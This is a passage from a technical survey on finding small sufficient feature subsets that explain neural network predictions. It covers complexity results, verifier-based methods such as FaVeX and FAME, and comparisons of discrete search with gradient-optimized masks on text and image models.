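For robust sufficiency, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) had already proved a stronger result in *Certification with an NP Oracle*. They showed that coming within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest set is Σ2p-hard for Boolean circuits. A ReLU network can compute the same function as a circuit without extra inputs, so the result also holds for ReLU networks with 0/1 features.

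Blanc and colleagues also gave a randomized algorithm with a weaker guarantee. Let C be the number of features in the smallest sufficient set for the hardest input, meaning the input that needs the most features. Counting each call to a solver as one step, the algorithm finds a sufficient set for any input in polynomial time, with at most a constant times C⁵ features. It estimates how often flipping each variable changes the output, on a balanced mix of yes and no inputs, and repeatedly fixes the most influential variable. But the bound depends on the hardest input rather than the one being explained, and it grows quickly with C, already reaching 243 times the constant when C is 3.

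### One prediction compared with the average prediction

The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues shows that the problem becomes easier if a set has to explain the model's predictions on average instead of a single prediction. The local value of a set S is the probability that defines probabilistic sufficiency for one input x, and the global value is its average over inputs x from the same distribution. The goal is to find a small set whose value is at least δ.

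The example model outputs yes if x1 or x2 is 1, and a fair coin flip sets each feature to 0 or 1. The local values below are for the input (0,1).

| Features fixed | Local value for (0,1) | Global value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| {1} | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| {2} | 1 | 3/4 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 at 0 lowers the local value, because whether the model outputs yes then depends entirely on x2. The global value, however, never falls when another feature is fixed, whatever the model or distribution. As with robust sufficiency, a search that deletes features one at a time therefore ends with a subset-minimal global set. If the distribution is a finite dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time.

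If the features are independent, the global value is also supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller set inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(S′ ∪ {i}) − v(S′), for S ⊆ S′ and i outside S′.

In the table, fixing x2 adds 1/8 to the global value when nothing else is fixed and 1/4 when x1 is already fixed. Local values don't follow the same rule, and the gain from fixing a feature can shrink or grow as others are fixed. For example, if a model outputs yes when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and the input is (1,1,1), fixing x1 adds 1/8 to the local value when nothing else is fixed, 0 when only x2 is already fixed, and 1/4 when only x3 is.

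Bassan and colleagues use supermodularity to show that, for a fixed dataset, a greedy search finds a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The search starts with no features and keeps adding the one that raises the global value most. But the independence condition is restrictive, because neighbouring pixels and the columns of a loan file are usually related. In their counterexample, the model uses only x1, and x2 is correlated with x1. Fixing x2 then adds 0.08 to the global value when x1 is free and nothing when x1 is fixed, which breaks supermodularity.

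For local explanations, they prove that no bounded approximation exists unless P = NP, even if the removed features can take their values from only one example (baseline sufficiency). "Bounded" here must mean within a fixed factor, since the whole input is always within a factor of n, the number of features. The global problem is easier, but it identifies the features that matter across all applicants, so it cannot explain why the lender accepted a particular one.

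### Networks with a simpler structure

The shortcut for perceptrons also works for neural additive models, whose score is a sum of small networks that each take one feature. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to bound how far each small network can lower the score. They compute these bounds in parallel and sort the features by them. A binary search then finds how many features must stay fixed. For 1,000 features, this search takes about 10 verifier calls, and the result is a minimum set.

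The drawback is that features cannot interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allowed each small network to take several features and found that the problem becomes Σ2p-hard again, even with a constant limit on the number of features per network. They conclude that finding the smallest sufficient subset takes exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case, but their theorem only rules out a polynomial number, under standard assumptions.

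The search becomes tractable again if the interactions are sparse, or if sufficiency is defined more strictly. Suppose the score is the sum of two small networks, one using x1 and x2 and the other x2 and x3. With x1 and x3 fixed, the networks contribute −2 and 3 if x2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if x2 is 1. The total is 1 either way, so {1,3} is sufficient for a positive score. Under the stricter definition, x2 can take a different value in each network, so the worst total is −4 and {1,3} fails. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. The stricter definition allows the verifier to analyse each network separately, and an integer-programming solver then picks the smallest set that passes.

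### What the theorems imply for the three searches

The deletion algorithm avoids searching over subsets because it needs only one verifier call per feature, but each call is still a coNP-complete problem. It also gives no useful bound on the size of the subset it returns. Suppose a model outputs yes if feature 1 is on or if features 2 to n are all on, and the input has every feature on. If the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it frees that feature and then has to keep the other n − 1, although feature 1 alone was enough. Some other input to this model needs n − 1 features. But Blanc and colleagues describe functions for which no input needs more than about log n features, yet some subset-minimal set contains a fixed share of all n.

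Backward selection and gradient descent also avoid the hard check, but they offer no guarantee about how far the result is from the minimum. The theorems apply to every polynomial-time method, so they give no reason to prefer either discrete search or gradients.

Another limit applies to backward selection but not to gradient descent or verifiers, which have access to the network's weights. Blanc and colleagues cite a theorem by Gupta and Manoj on methods that can only query a model. Even for monotone classifiers, when the smallest sufficient set has size k, the number of queries such a method needs to find one is on the order of n raised to a power proportional to k. That is roughly as many as it would take to try every set of that size, and the result holds whether or not P equals NP.

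### Hard cases and ordinary ones

All of these are worst-case results. They show that every fast method fails on some networks and inputs, but the proofs build those networks from logic puzzles, and training may never produce anything similar. Barceló and colleagues name this as a limitation of their analysis and call for measures of how hard a model is to explain in practice. Bassan and colleagues likewise note in their 2025 paper that the theorems do not directly determine the running time of heuristics.

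For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority class of the most similar training examples, explanation problems can be hard in the worst case but quick to solve in practice. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the smallest robust set is NP-hard for these models, and Σ2p-complete for 0/1 features when at least three neighbours vote. Yet for classifiers that use only the single nearest example, standard solvers computed explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, even for NP-hard problems. For small neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues used solvers that found minimum explanations on some tabular datasets but not on MNIST digits. Only experiments can show whether the search is practical for a given trained network, because complexity theory cannot predict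 this.

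## How far verified explanations scale

Verified explanations take longer to compute for larger inputs, which require more calls to the verifier, and for larger networks, which make each call slower. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban timed their program, FaVeX, on four networks that classify MNIST digits. The table gives each network's size in ReLUs, because each ReLU may force the verifier to consider two cases.

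| ReLUs | ε | Pixels in the explanation, of 784 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 (9%) | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 (11%) | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 (32%) | 45 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 (58%) | 4 hours |

The figures are averages over 100 images for the two small networks, ten for the third and only three for the largest. The two larger networks differ from the small ones in more than size, because they had special training that makes proofs easier, and a limit of 60 seconds per call kept their times down.

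On CIFAR-10 photographs, at ε = 16/255, explaining the largest network's predictions took 7 hours per image, and the explanations contained 731 of 1,024 pixels (71%). The verifier found no counterexamples for this network on either dataset. Every pixel in these explanations was kept because the verifier timed out, so nobody knows how many of them are needed for the prediction.

### Why features can't be freed separately

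The deletion algorithm has to run its proofs one at a time, because each one depends on which features are already free. It would be faster to test every feature separately, on many processors at once, and free all those that pass, but this can free too many.

The lender's applicant (1,1,1,0) scores 7 points and needs 3. If only x1 can vary, the lowest possible score is 4, and if only x2 can vary, it is 5, so both features pass the test. But if both can vary, the applicant could become (0,0,1,0), who scores 2 and is rejected. All four features pass on their own, so this shortcut would return the empty set, even though the score can fall to −2 when nothing is fixed.

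Boumazouza and colleagues point out that parallel tests do work for deciding which features to keep. Once x1 is free, also freeing any one of the other three features can lower the score to 2. These three tests are independent, so a program can run them at the same time. It can also keep all three features at once, because freeing more features never removes a counterexample.

### One certificate for a whole batch

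To free many features together, FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses more of the verifier's output than a yes or a no. It relies on CROWN, a fast approximate verifier that bounds a network's scores with linear functions. If p is the predicted class, CROWN finds weights w_i and a constant b_i for every other class i such that

f_i(z) − f_p(z) ≤ w_i · z + b_i for every input z in the domain.

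As long as the right-hand side is at most 0, class i cannot overtake p. Its value at the observed input x is normally negative, and its distance from 0 is a budget B_i. Letting feature j vary can raise the right-hand side by at most some cost a_ij, which depends on the feature's weight and on how far it may move. The costs simply add up because the bound is linear. All features in a batch A can therefore vary together if

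Σ a_ij ≤ B_i for every other class i, summing over the features j in A.

The lender's rule is already linear, so the bound is exact. The only other class is "no", and the margin over it can fall by at most 7 − 3 = 4. Freeing x1, x2, x3 and x4 can lower the margin by 3, 2, 2 and 2 respectively. Freeing x1 and x2 together could lower it by 5, which exceeds the limit. Freeing x2 and x3 could lower it by exactly 4, which is allowed, and leaves the explanation {1,4}. With only two classes, starting with the features that reduce the margin least frees as many as the bound allows.

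With more classes, freeing a feature uses part of several budgets. Finding the largest batch that fits within all of them is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule instead. For each feature, it finds the largest share of any budget that freeing the feature would use, then frees the feature for which that share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two other classes, whose budgets are 10 and 20.

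| Feature | Cost for class 1 | Cost for class 2 | Highest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 2 (20%) | 8 (40%) | 40% |
| j2 | 7 (70%) | 4 (20%) | 70% |
| j3 | 3 (30%) | 3 (15%) | 30% |

The greedy rule frees j3 first and then j1, which together use 5 of the 10 units for class 1 and 11 of the 20 for class 2. Adding j2 would bring the total for class 1 to 12, which is over the limit of 10, so j2 stays fixed. In a single round on real networks, an exact solver freed only six to nine more pixels on average than the greedy rule and took roughly 9 to 13 times as long.

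### Tightening the bounds round by round

The weak point of this certificate is the linear bound, which gets looser as more features vary. If CROWN computes the bound with every feature free, the right-hand side may already be above 0 at the observed input. FAME then has no budget and cannot free any features.

FAME therefore uses CROWN to compute bounds that only have to hold when at most m features change at once, and frees at most m features in that round. It then recomputes the bounds, letting all the freed features vary along with at most m others. These bounds are often tight enough to free another batch. FAME tries different values of m and stops when it can free no more features. For a convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.05, repeating the rounds reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

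Finally, FAME tests the features that remain after the batches, one by one or in groups, again with CROWN. This step does need a traversal order, but only for those features.

The resulting set is robustly sufficient, because CROWN never underestimates the range of outputs the network can produce. It is minimal only in the sense that CROWN's bounds cannot justify freeing another feature. For a stronger guarantee, an optional second phase uses an adversarial attack, which searches for inputs that change the prediction, to identify features that must stay. VeriX+ then tests the rest with the exact verifier Marabou. The table compares FAME with VeriX+ alone and excludes images with an empty explanation.

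| Network | ε | VeriX+ alone | FAME, first phase | FAME, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 pixels (36%), 13.9 s | 225 (29%), 8.8 s | 224 (29%), 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 (20%), 56.7 s | 122 (16%), 5.6 s | 114 (14%), 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 (31%), 56.2 s | 333 (32%), 5.3 s | 333 (32%), 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 (33%), 185.0 s | 322 (31%), 7.4 s | 322 (31%), 138.1 s |

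For the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME's first phase was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and found a smaller set. A smaller set can exist because VeriX+ finds one that is subset-minimal but not necessarily minimum. The two times are not directly comparable, since VeriX+ also tries to prove that no pixel can be dropped. With that step included, FAME took 138 seconds, only a quarter less than VeriX+. The second phase accounted for 131 of those seconds and removed no pixels on average, so a user who only needs a guarantee of sufficiency could skip it here.

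On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues attribute this to FAME's fallback when the batches fail, a binary search with CROWN, which proves less than Marabou. Their figures for this network are hard to reconcile. The average explanation had 243 pixels after one round and 333 after all rounds, although further rounds can only free more pixels and so make an explanation smaller. The two averages may cover different images.

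All four networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers. This one has five convolutional layers and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. At ε = 2/255, VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory on the ResNet. FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels in a single round, but 476 with repeated rounds, which took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. For the complete procedure, they report an average of 241 freed pixels over the full set of images, which leaves 783 pixels, or 76% of the photograph, in the explanation. They attribute much of this to loose bounds.

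### Reusing work from the previous proof

FaVeX keeps the one-by-one search but makes it faster by reusing information from the verifier's run on the previous feature. The verifier uses branch and bound, first trying to prove that the prediction holds with approximate bounds. If they are too loose, it picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Each case has tighter bounds, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

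Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm usually differ by one free feature, so the splits that helped with one query often help with the next. FaVeX saves the final cases and starts the next query from them. In one small example, the verifier splits on neuron 13 and then, where neuron 13 is inactive, on neuron 11. The next query starts with those three cases instead of one. The verifier must still prove each case again, because the new query covers more inputs, but it doesn't have to search for the same splits again.

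FaVeX also reuses its failed attacks. Before attempting a proof, the verifier searches for a counterexample with a few steps of gradient descent. FaVeX starts this search where the last attack ended, which is usually close to a change of prediction, and varies only the newly freed feature, whereas an ordinary attack would start afresh and vary all the free features. For the lender's applicant, suppose x1 is free and the last attack ended at (0,1,1,0), with a score of 4. When the algorithm tries to free x2, changing x2 alone gives (0,0,1,0), with a score of 2. This is a counterexample, so the algorithm can keep x2 in the explanation without attempting a proof. In practice, FaVeX tries 128 starting values for the new feature in parallel.

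The third change is that FaVeX starts with VeriX+'s binary search over groups of features, but tests the remaining features one at a time once it finds one it cannot free. By then, few groups can vary together, so testing more of them wastes time.

De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with a pure binary search on the two small networks. Both programs used the same verifier and traversal order, and their explanations were the same size.

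| ReLUs and dataset | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, MNIST | 0.1 | 71 of 784 (9%) | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20, traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 of 1,024 (34%) | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100, MNIST | 0.2 | 83 of 784 (11%) | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100, traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 of 1,024 (28%) | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 of 1,024 (20%) | 198 s | 14 s |

The speed-up ranges from 3 to 16 times, and most of it comes from the attack. For the larger traffic-sign network, reusing the splits reduced the time from 477 seconds to 275, adding the attack reduced it to 55, and switching to single features reduced it to 30.

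FaVeX also changes the traversal order. VeriX+ ranks a feature by how low the predicted class's score can fall when that feature varies, whereas FaVeX ranks it by how small the gap between that score and the highest score among the other classes can become. On CIFAR-10 with 100 ReLUs, this reduced the average explanation from 223 pixels to 204. On MNIST with 100 ReLUs, both versions of the new order gave larger explanations than VeriX+'s order did.

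### When most queries time out

These techniques help less on the larger networks. In a network with tens of thousands of ReLUs, a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next, and reusing splits saved no time. De Palma and colleagues therefore also changed what the algorithm does after a timeout.

Once the standard algorithm starts keeping features because of timeouts, the set of free features barely grows, which limits the attacks' ability to find a counterexample. FaVeX can instead mark such a feature as unknown and let it vary in all later queries. The other features are either invariant or counterfactual. The verifier has proved that invariant features can vary without changing the prediction. Counterfactual features produced a counterexample when they varied along with the invariant and unknown ones. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown features,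 and fixing all of them still guarantees the prediction.

A small network with nine features, trained on breast cancer data, shows the difference at ε = 0.6. Both versions of the algorithm prove that the first five features can vary, find a counterexample for x6 and time out on x7. The standard version then fixes x7, proves that x8 can vary, times out on x9 and returns {6,7,9}. The new version lets x7 keep varying, finds counterexamples for x8 and x9, and returns {6,7,8,9}, with x7 marked as unknown.

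On the network with 230,000 ReLUs, the new version found counterexamples for hundreds of pixels where the standard algorithm had found none.

| Dataset | ε | Standard explanation | New explanation | Counterfactual pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 452 of 784 pixels (58%), 4 hours | 457 (58%), 74 minutes | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 of 1,024 (71%), 7 hours | 733 (72%), 109 minutes | 467 |

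De Palma and colleagues regard the counterfactual pixels as the more important part of the explanation, and show a digit for which these pixels suggest a recognisable change of shape. But a feature can be counterfactual without being necessary. In the breast cancer example, the standard algorithm proved that x8 can vary as long as x6, x7 and x9 stay fixed. The counterexample for x8 exists only because x7 was allowed to change too. The labels also depend on the traversal order. For the CIFAR-10 images above, VeriX+'s order gave an explanation of almost the same size, 736 pixels, but with 522 counterfactual pixels instead of 467.

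### Proofs on a smaller network

Each call also runs faster on a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike for all the inputs in question. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.9 and 1, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 2 and 3. The program can delete both neurons and add a range from 4.5 to 5 to the next neuron's input. The smaller network then outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score.

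A set of features is sufficient for the smaller network if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. The set is then sufficient for the original network too. A set that is sufficient for the original network can still fail this test, because merging neurons widens the ranges of possible scores. In a toy example, fixing one feature is enough for the original network. With three neurons merged, the predicted class's score ranges from 17 to 59 and the other class's from 4 to 28, so the ranges overlap and the proof fails. With only two of them merged, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, and the proof succeeds.

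The algorithm starts with a network reduced to 10% of its neurons by merging, and goes through the features one by one. If a proof fails, it takes a counterexample from the small network and runs the original network on it. If the original network's prediction changes too, the feature has to stay. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm tries again with 20% of the neurons, then 30%, and so on up to the full network. The result is the same subset-minimal set that the deletion algorithm would find if it tested the features in the same order, provided that the verifier settles every query on the full network.

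The method saves time because a small network is enough to settle many of the features. For the traffic-sign network, one query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Stopping at 10% would be even faster, but the explanations would be much larger, with 507 of 784 pixels on MNIST.

| Dataset | ε | Time on the full network | Time with merging | Size at the time limit, full network | Size at the time limit, with merging |
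|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 (52%) | 204 (26%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 (44%) | 308 (30%) |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 502 of 1,024 (49%) | 231 (23%) |

The time limits were 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs. The explanations differ in size only because the slower method had made less progress when time ran out. A user can stop either method at any point and still have a sufficient set, but merging produces a smaller one in the same time.

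### Text and transformers

FaVeX handles only ReLU networks, but Bassan and colleagues also tested networks with sigmoid neurons and a small text classifier from an annual competition for verifiers. The text classifier classifies questions about medical safety, and the free features vary within a small ball in the space of sentence embeddings. Merging neurons reduced the time only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds because this network has few non-linear neurons to merge. The explanations averaged 6.7 features with or without merging.

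Verified explanations exist for transformers, such as those Wu, Li and colleagues produced for film reviews (ε = 0.05 in the embedding space), but only for models far smaller than current language models. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explained has 17 million parameters, while Xing and colleagues applied gradient-optimized masks to models more than 400 times that size. De Palma and colleagues expect that explaining other kinds of network at scale will first require better verifiers. They also expect that text may need substantially different methods, because words are discrete and brightness values are not.

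### Models that are cheap to explain

The computation required also depends on the model, and whoever trains it can choose one that is easier to explain. Even a minimum explanation is feasible to compute for a neural additive model. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues rank the features without computing exactly how far each one can lower the score.

Suppose the verifier has shown that the largest drop in score one feature can cause is between 1 and 3 points, and that the largest drop another can cause is between 2 and 6. The ranges overlap, so we don't yet know which feature can lower the score more. The verifier then checks whether the second feature could lower the score by more than 4 points. If it can, its range narrows to 4 to 6, so it can lower the score more than the first. Bassan and colleagues found that three calls to the verifier per feature were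 often enough, and these calls involve only the small networks.

They compared this method with the deletion algorithm on three tabular datasets, with a 600-second time limit. The table gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time.

| Dataset | Features | ε | Minimum set | Deletion, columns in order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.01 | 4.0, 36 s | 16.6, 635 s | 16.3, 637 s |
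| Credit | 20 | 0.5 | 3.8, 133 s | 12.4, 474 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| Home equity loans | 23 | 0.5 | 5.6, 318 s | 15.6, 146 s | 9.5, 250 s |

The new method's large lead on the breast cancer data may partly reflect the time limit. The deletion runs there averaged more than the limit, so most of them probably stopped early, and their 16 features likely include some that the algorithm had not tested. On the credit data, deletion with a good order came very close to the minimum, though it took three times as long. On the home equity data, the new method was slower than deletion because ranking the features took so long, but its explanations were much smaller.

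The same experiments show that sampling is not a reliable substitute for proofs, even for such simple models. Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which reduced the time to between 5 and 7 seconds. At ε = 0.5, however, a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home equity data. Each small network takes only one number as input, but the samples still missed some of the low points in its output.

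Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output both a prediction and a subset of features sufficient for that prediction. During training, the network runs a second time with the selected features kept and the others filled in. The training loss penalises large selections and differences between the two predictions. This is close to the preservation objective for continuous masks, except that gradient descent adjusts the network's weights once, during training, instead of a new mask for every input. For robust sufficiency, an attack within the radius ε chooses the values of the omitted features during training.

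After training, the network produces an explanation in a single run, but without a proof. The attack may have missed a counterexample, and the network may select a subset that is too small or too large for an input it has never seen. Proving that the subset is robustly sufficient still requires a verifier call, which may time out on a large network. The method also cannot explain a model already in use without further training, which can change the predictions being explained.

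## Whether discrete search beats gradient descent at equal compute

Testing baseline sufficiency takes no verifier, so one can compare discrete search with gradient descent by giving each the same number of model runs to explain the same prediction and measuring which finds better subsets. Hase and colleagues ran what is still the most carefully controlled comparison, on text classifiers, in 2021. Discrete search found much better subsets than gradient descent, and even random guessing beat gradient descent. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond text and the one gradient method they tested.

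### The experiment on text classifiers

Hase and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, on six datasets. These were SNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), FEVER (claims to check against a document), MultiRC (reading comprehension questions), Evidence Inference (questions about medical trials), and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). For each dataset, they trained ten models and explained predictions for 500 texts. If an example had a question and a document, a search could remove words only from the document. They removed a word by setting the model's attention to it to zero.

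The score is the probability of the original prediction on the full text minus its probability with only the kept words, in percentage points. A drop from 90% to 75% gives a score of 15. Lower is better, and a negative score means the model was more confident with only the kept words. The published scores are averages over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation, with forward and backward passes counted equally.

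Random search draws subsets of exactly the allowed size, runs the model on each, and returns the best one.

Parallel local search also tests real subsets, but each run searches near the best subset it has found so far. It uses ten runs, each starting from a random subset and limited to 100 tests. At each step, a run swaps a kept word for a removed one, or makes several swaps if it has already tested the nearest subsets. It moves to the new subset only if the score improves. Under the lender's rule, with room for two features, a run that starts at {2,3} has 4 points. Swapping x3 for x1 gives {1,2}, with 5 points, so the run moves there. A swap avoids the fractional masks that kept the fixed-size continuous mask close to {2,3}. Local search can still get stuck, which is one reason to start from several subsets. For example, if a model needs both a signature and a stamp and the current subset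 has neither, no single swap helps.

The gradient search described earlier uses the Gumbel-Softmax estimator to adjust each word's probability of being kept. Each update takes two passes, so the budget allows fewer than 500 updates.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Gradient search | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 17.55 | −1.54 | −1.65 |
| BoolQ | 120 | 5.12 | −0.58 | −1.17 |
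| FEVER | 279 | 0.66 | −1.51 | −2.04 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −0.09 | −7.42 | −10.17 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −10.57 | −17.05 | −20.76 |

Random search beat gradient search on all five datasets in the table, and again on a second set of models that Hase and colleagues had also trained on texts with missing words. It also beat gradient search in every comparison when they looked for the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. On BoolQ, removing the words random search chose lowered confidence by 56 points, compared with 30 for gradient search. Local search beat random search on every dataset in the table, by the most on the two with the longest texts.

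The discrete searches had 1,000 passes for each of the four sizes, which could be unfair to gradient search because a single gradient run can rank the words for all sizes. But with 250 passes per size, random search still scored −1.34 on SNLI and 0.09 on BoolQ, well ahead of gradient search with its full budget. Counting time instead of passes would not have helped gradient search either. For 500 of the longest texts at one size, gradient search took ten hours, while random and local search took five hours each. Local search can run ten candidates together on a graphics processor, but gradient updates have to run one after another.

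### How close local search comes to the optimum

For the 500 shortest SST-2 sentences, most with ten words or fewer, Hase and colleagues could test every subset. The best possible score was −0.91. Local search and random search both reached it, while the attribution method LIME scored a worse 1.98. Hase and colleagues did not report results for gradient search on this dataset.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are only 252 ways to keep five words out of ten, and a budget of 1,000 tests is enough to try them all. Nobody knows the optimum for long documents, but local search was still improving on FEVER when its budget ran out, so it had probably not found the best subsets.

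### Why random search did so well

Random search's chance of finding a good subset of words depends on the share of subsets that are good, not on the total number. A 120-word passage has about 3.7 billion six-word subsets, and random search tests at most 1,000 of them. If one subset in 200 is nearly as good as the best, 1,000 random draws will include at least one of these more than 99% of the time.

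Random search also measures the final score of every subset it draws. The gradient search of Hase and colleagues measured its score only once every 20 updates, so it chose its answer from about two dozen candidates. Discrete search may win because it optimizes the same metric used to evaluate it, which is a reason to use it when the goal is to find a sufficient subset. Even so, gradient search pursued almost the same goal, since its loss also rewards a high probability for the original prediction.

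However, searching over real subsets does not guarantee a good score. Anchors does this, but it optimizes its own probabilistic criterion, and it scored worse than gradient search on four of the five datasets. Taylor search also moves between real subsets, but it uses the gradient to predict which swap will help most, and it scored worse than random search on all five. The successful methods measured the final score on many subsets and chose those subsets without relying on gradients.

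The gradient search might have done better with other settings. Hase and colleagues tuned it on BoolQ and then used the same settings for every dataset. It penalizes the squared difference between the number of words kept and the target, 5% of the text, with a weight of only 0.001. At the start, the search keeps about half the words. That is 54 too many for a 120-word BoolQ passage, which gives a penalty of about 2.9, but only 10 too many for a 24-word SNLI example, which gives a penalty of 0.1. The penalty therefore did little to push the search toward small subsets on SNLI, which may help explain why the search lost by the widest margin there. But it also lost on BoolQ, the dataset used for tuning.

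The scores also measure something slightly different from the size of the smallest sufficient subset. If a model's confidence falls 17 points, from 95% to 78%, its prediction doesn't change, so a method with a worse score could still return a sufficient subset as small as a better-scoring method's.

### Adding words until the prediction returns

Each word a language model predicts needs its own explanation, so the search has to be fast. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) proposed greedy rationalization, a form of forward selection, in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. It starts with only the last word of the context, because the model needs that word to predict the next one. It then repeatedly adds the earlier word that most raises the probability of the original prediction, and stops when that prediction is again the most likely. In one example, the word to predict is "bark" and the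 subset contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" raises the probability of "bark" to 41%, while adding "hungry" raises it to only 13%, so the algorithm adds "loud".

Finding seven words in a 40-word context this way takes about 220 runs, but each run processes only a few words. On GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, an explanation took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds when the model processed the full context with the other words masked.

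Vafa and colleagues tested the method on short passages with an irrelevant sentence in the middle. For example, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a bad dream about a grandmother, and then names the capital. The researchers compared the method with rankings based on gradients or attention weights, adding words in ranked order until the model made its original prediction again.

| Method | Average words kept | Size relative to the minimum | Explanations without irrelevant words |
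|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 times | 43% |
| Attention, average of all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 times | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 times | 13% |
| Size of the gradient | 22.5 | 4.1 times | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 times | 0% |

The comparison with the minimum covers only 40 examples, all with a sufficient subset of at most six words, because exhaustive search took too long on the others. Forward selection can fail when words matter only in combination, so Carter and colleagues avoided it. On these easier examples, forward selection usually came close to the minimum.

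In a second test, volunteers chose the words they needed to guess the end of a story passage. They needed six words on average, compared with 17.9 for greedy rationalization and 48.7 for the best attention ranking. Yet the first five words of the attention ranking matched the volunteers' choices better than the first five from greedy rationalization. The attention ranking found relevant words but was bad at completing a sufficient set. Unlike a fixed ranking, greedy rationalization measures each word's effect together with the words already chosen.

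Before these tests, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with missing words. Without that step, greedy explanations grew to 13.1 words but were still shorter than the best attention-based ones, at 19.5. None of the other methods optimized a mask, and most of them needed far fewer passes. The results therefore favour discrete search over gradients as a way to rank words, but they do not show how it compares with gradient descent on a mask.

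### Comparisons on images and multimodal models

The head-to-head comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use images, often with multimodal language models. No one has yet compared the two methods at equal compute on the words in a recent large language model's prompt.

In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) divided each image into regions of similar colour and added them greedily, much as Vafa and colleagues added words. They compared the result with iGOS++, the gradient-optimized mask that combines preservation and deletion. The main measure was the average probability of the model's output as the regions were restored in ranked order. Greedy search scored higher on all four models and both tasks. For captions from a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.56 for iGOS++. But it took 436 seconds per explanation instead of 63, and across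 all tests it took 5 to 20 times as long. It used less memory because it did not store intermediate values for a backward pass.

Later searches need fewer model runs. *PhaseWin* (2026) describes a greedy-like search in which the number of runs grows almost in proportion to the number of regions instead of to its square. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and skips the full ranking. Its method, TRACE, looks for the best set of a fixed size, such as 10 out of 64 regions. It draws 32 random sets and makes the regions in the best seven more likely in the next draw. After five rounds it has tested about 160 sets, and it returns the best one.

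Gu and colleagues ran TRACE on pictures for which a model had wrongly answered whether an object was present. They showed the model only the selected regions and checked whether it gave the right answer. This tests whether the regions are enough for the correct answer, rather than for the model's original answer.

| Model | Method | Answers corrected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | TRACE | 94% | 15.8 s |
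| | iGOS++ | 73% | 22.0 s |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | TRACE | 96% | 22.3 s |
| | iGOS++ | 70% | 22.5 s |

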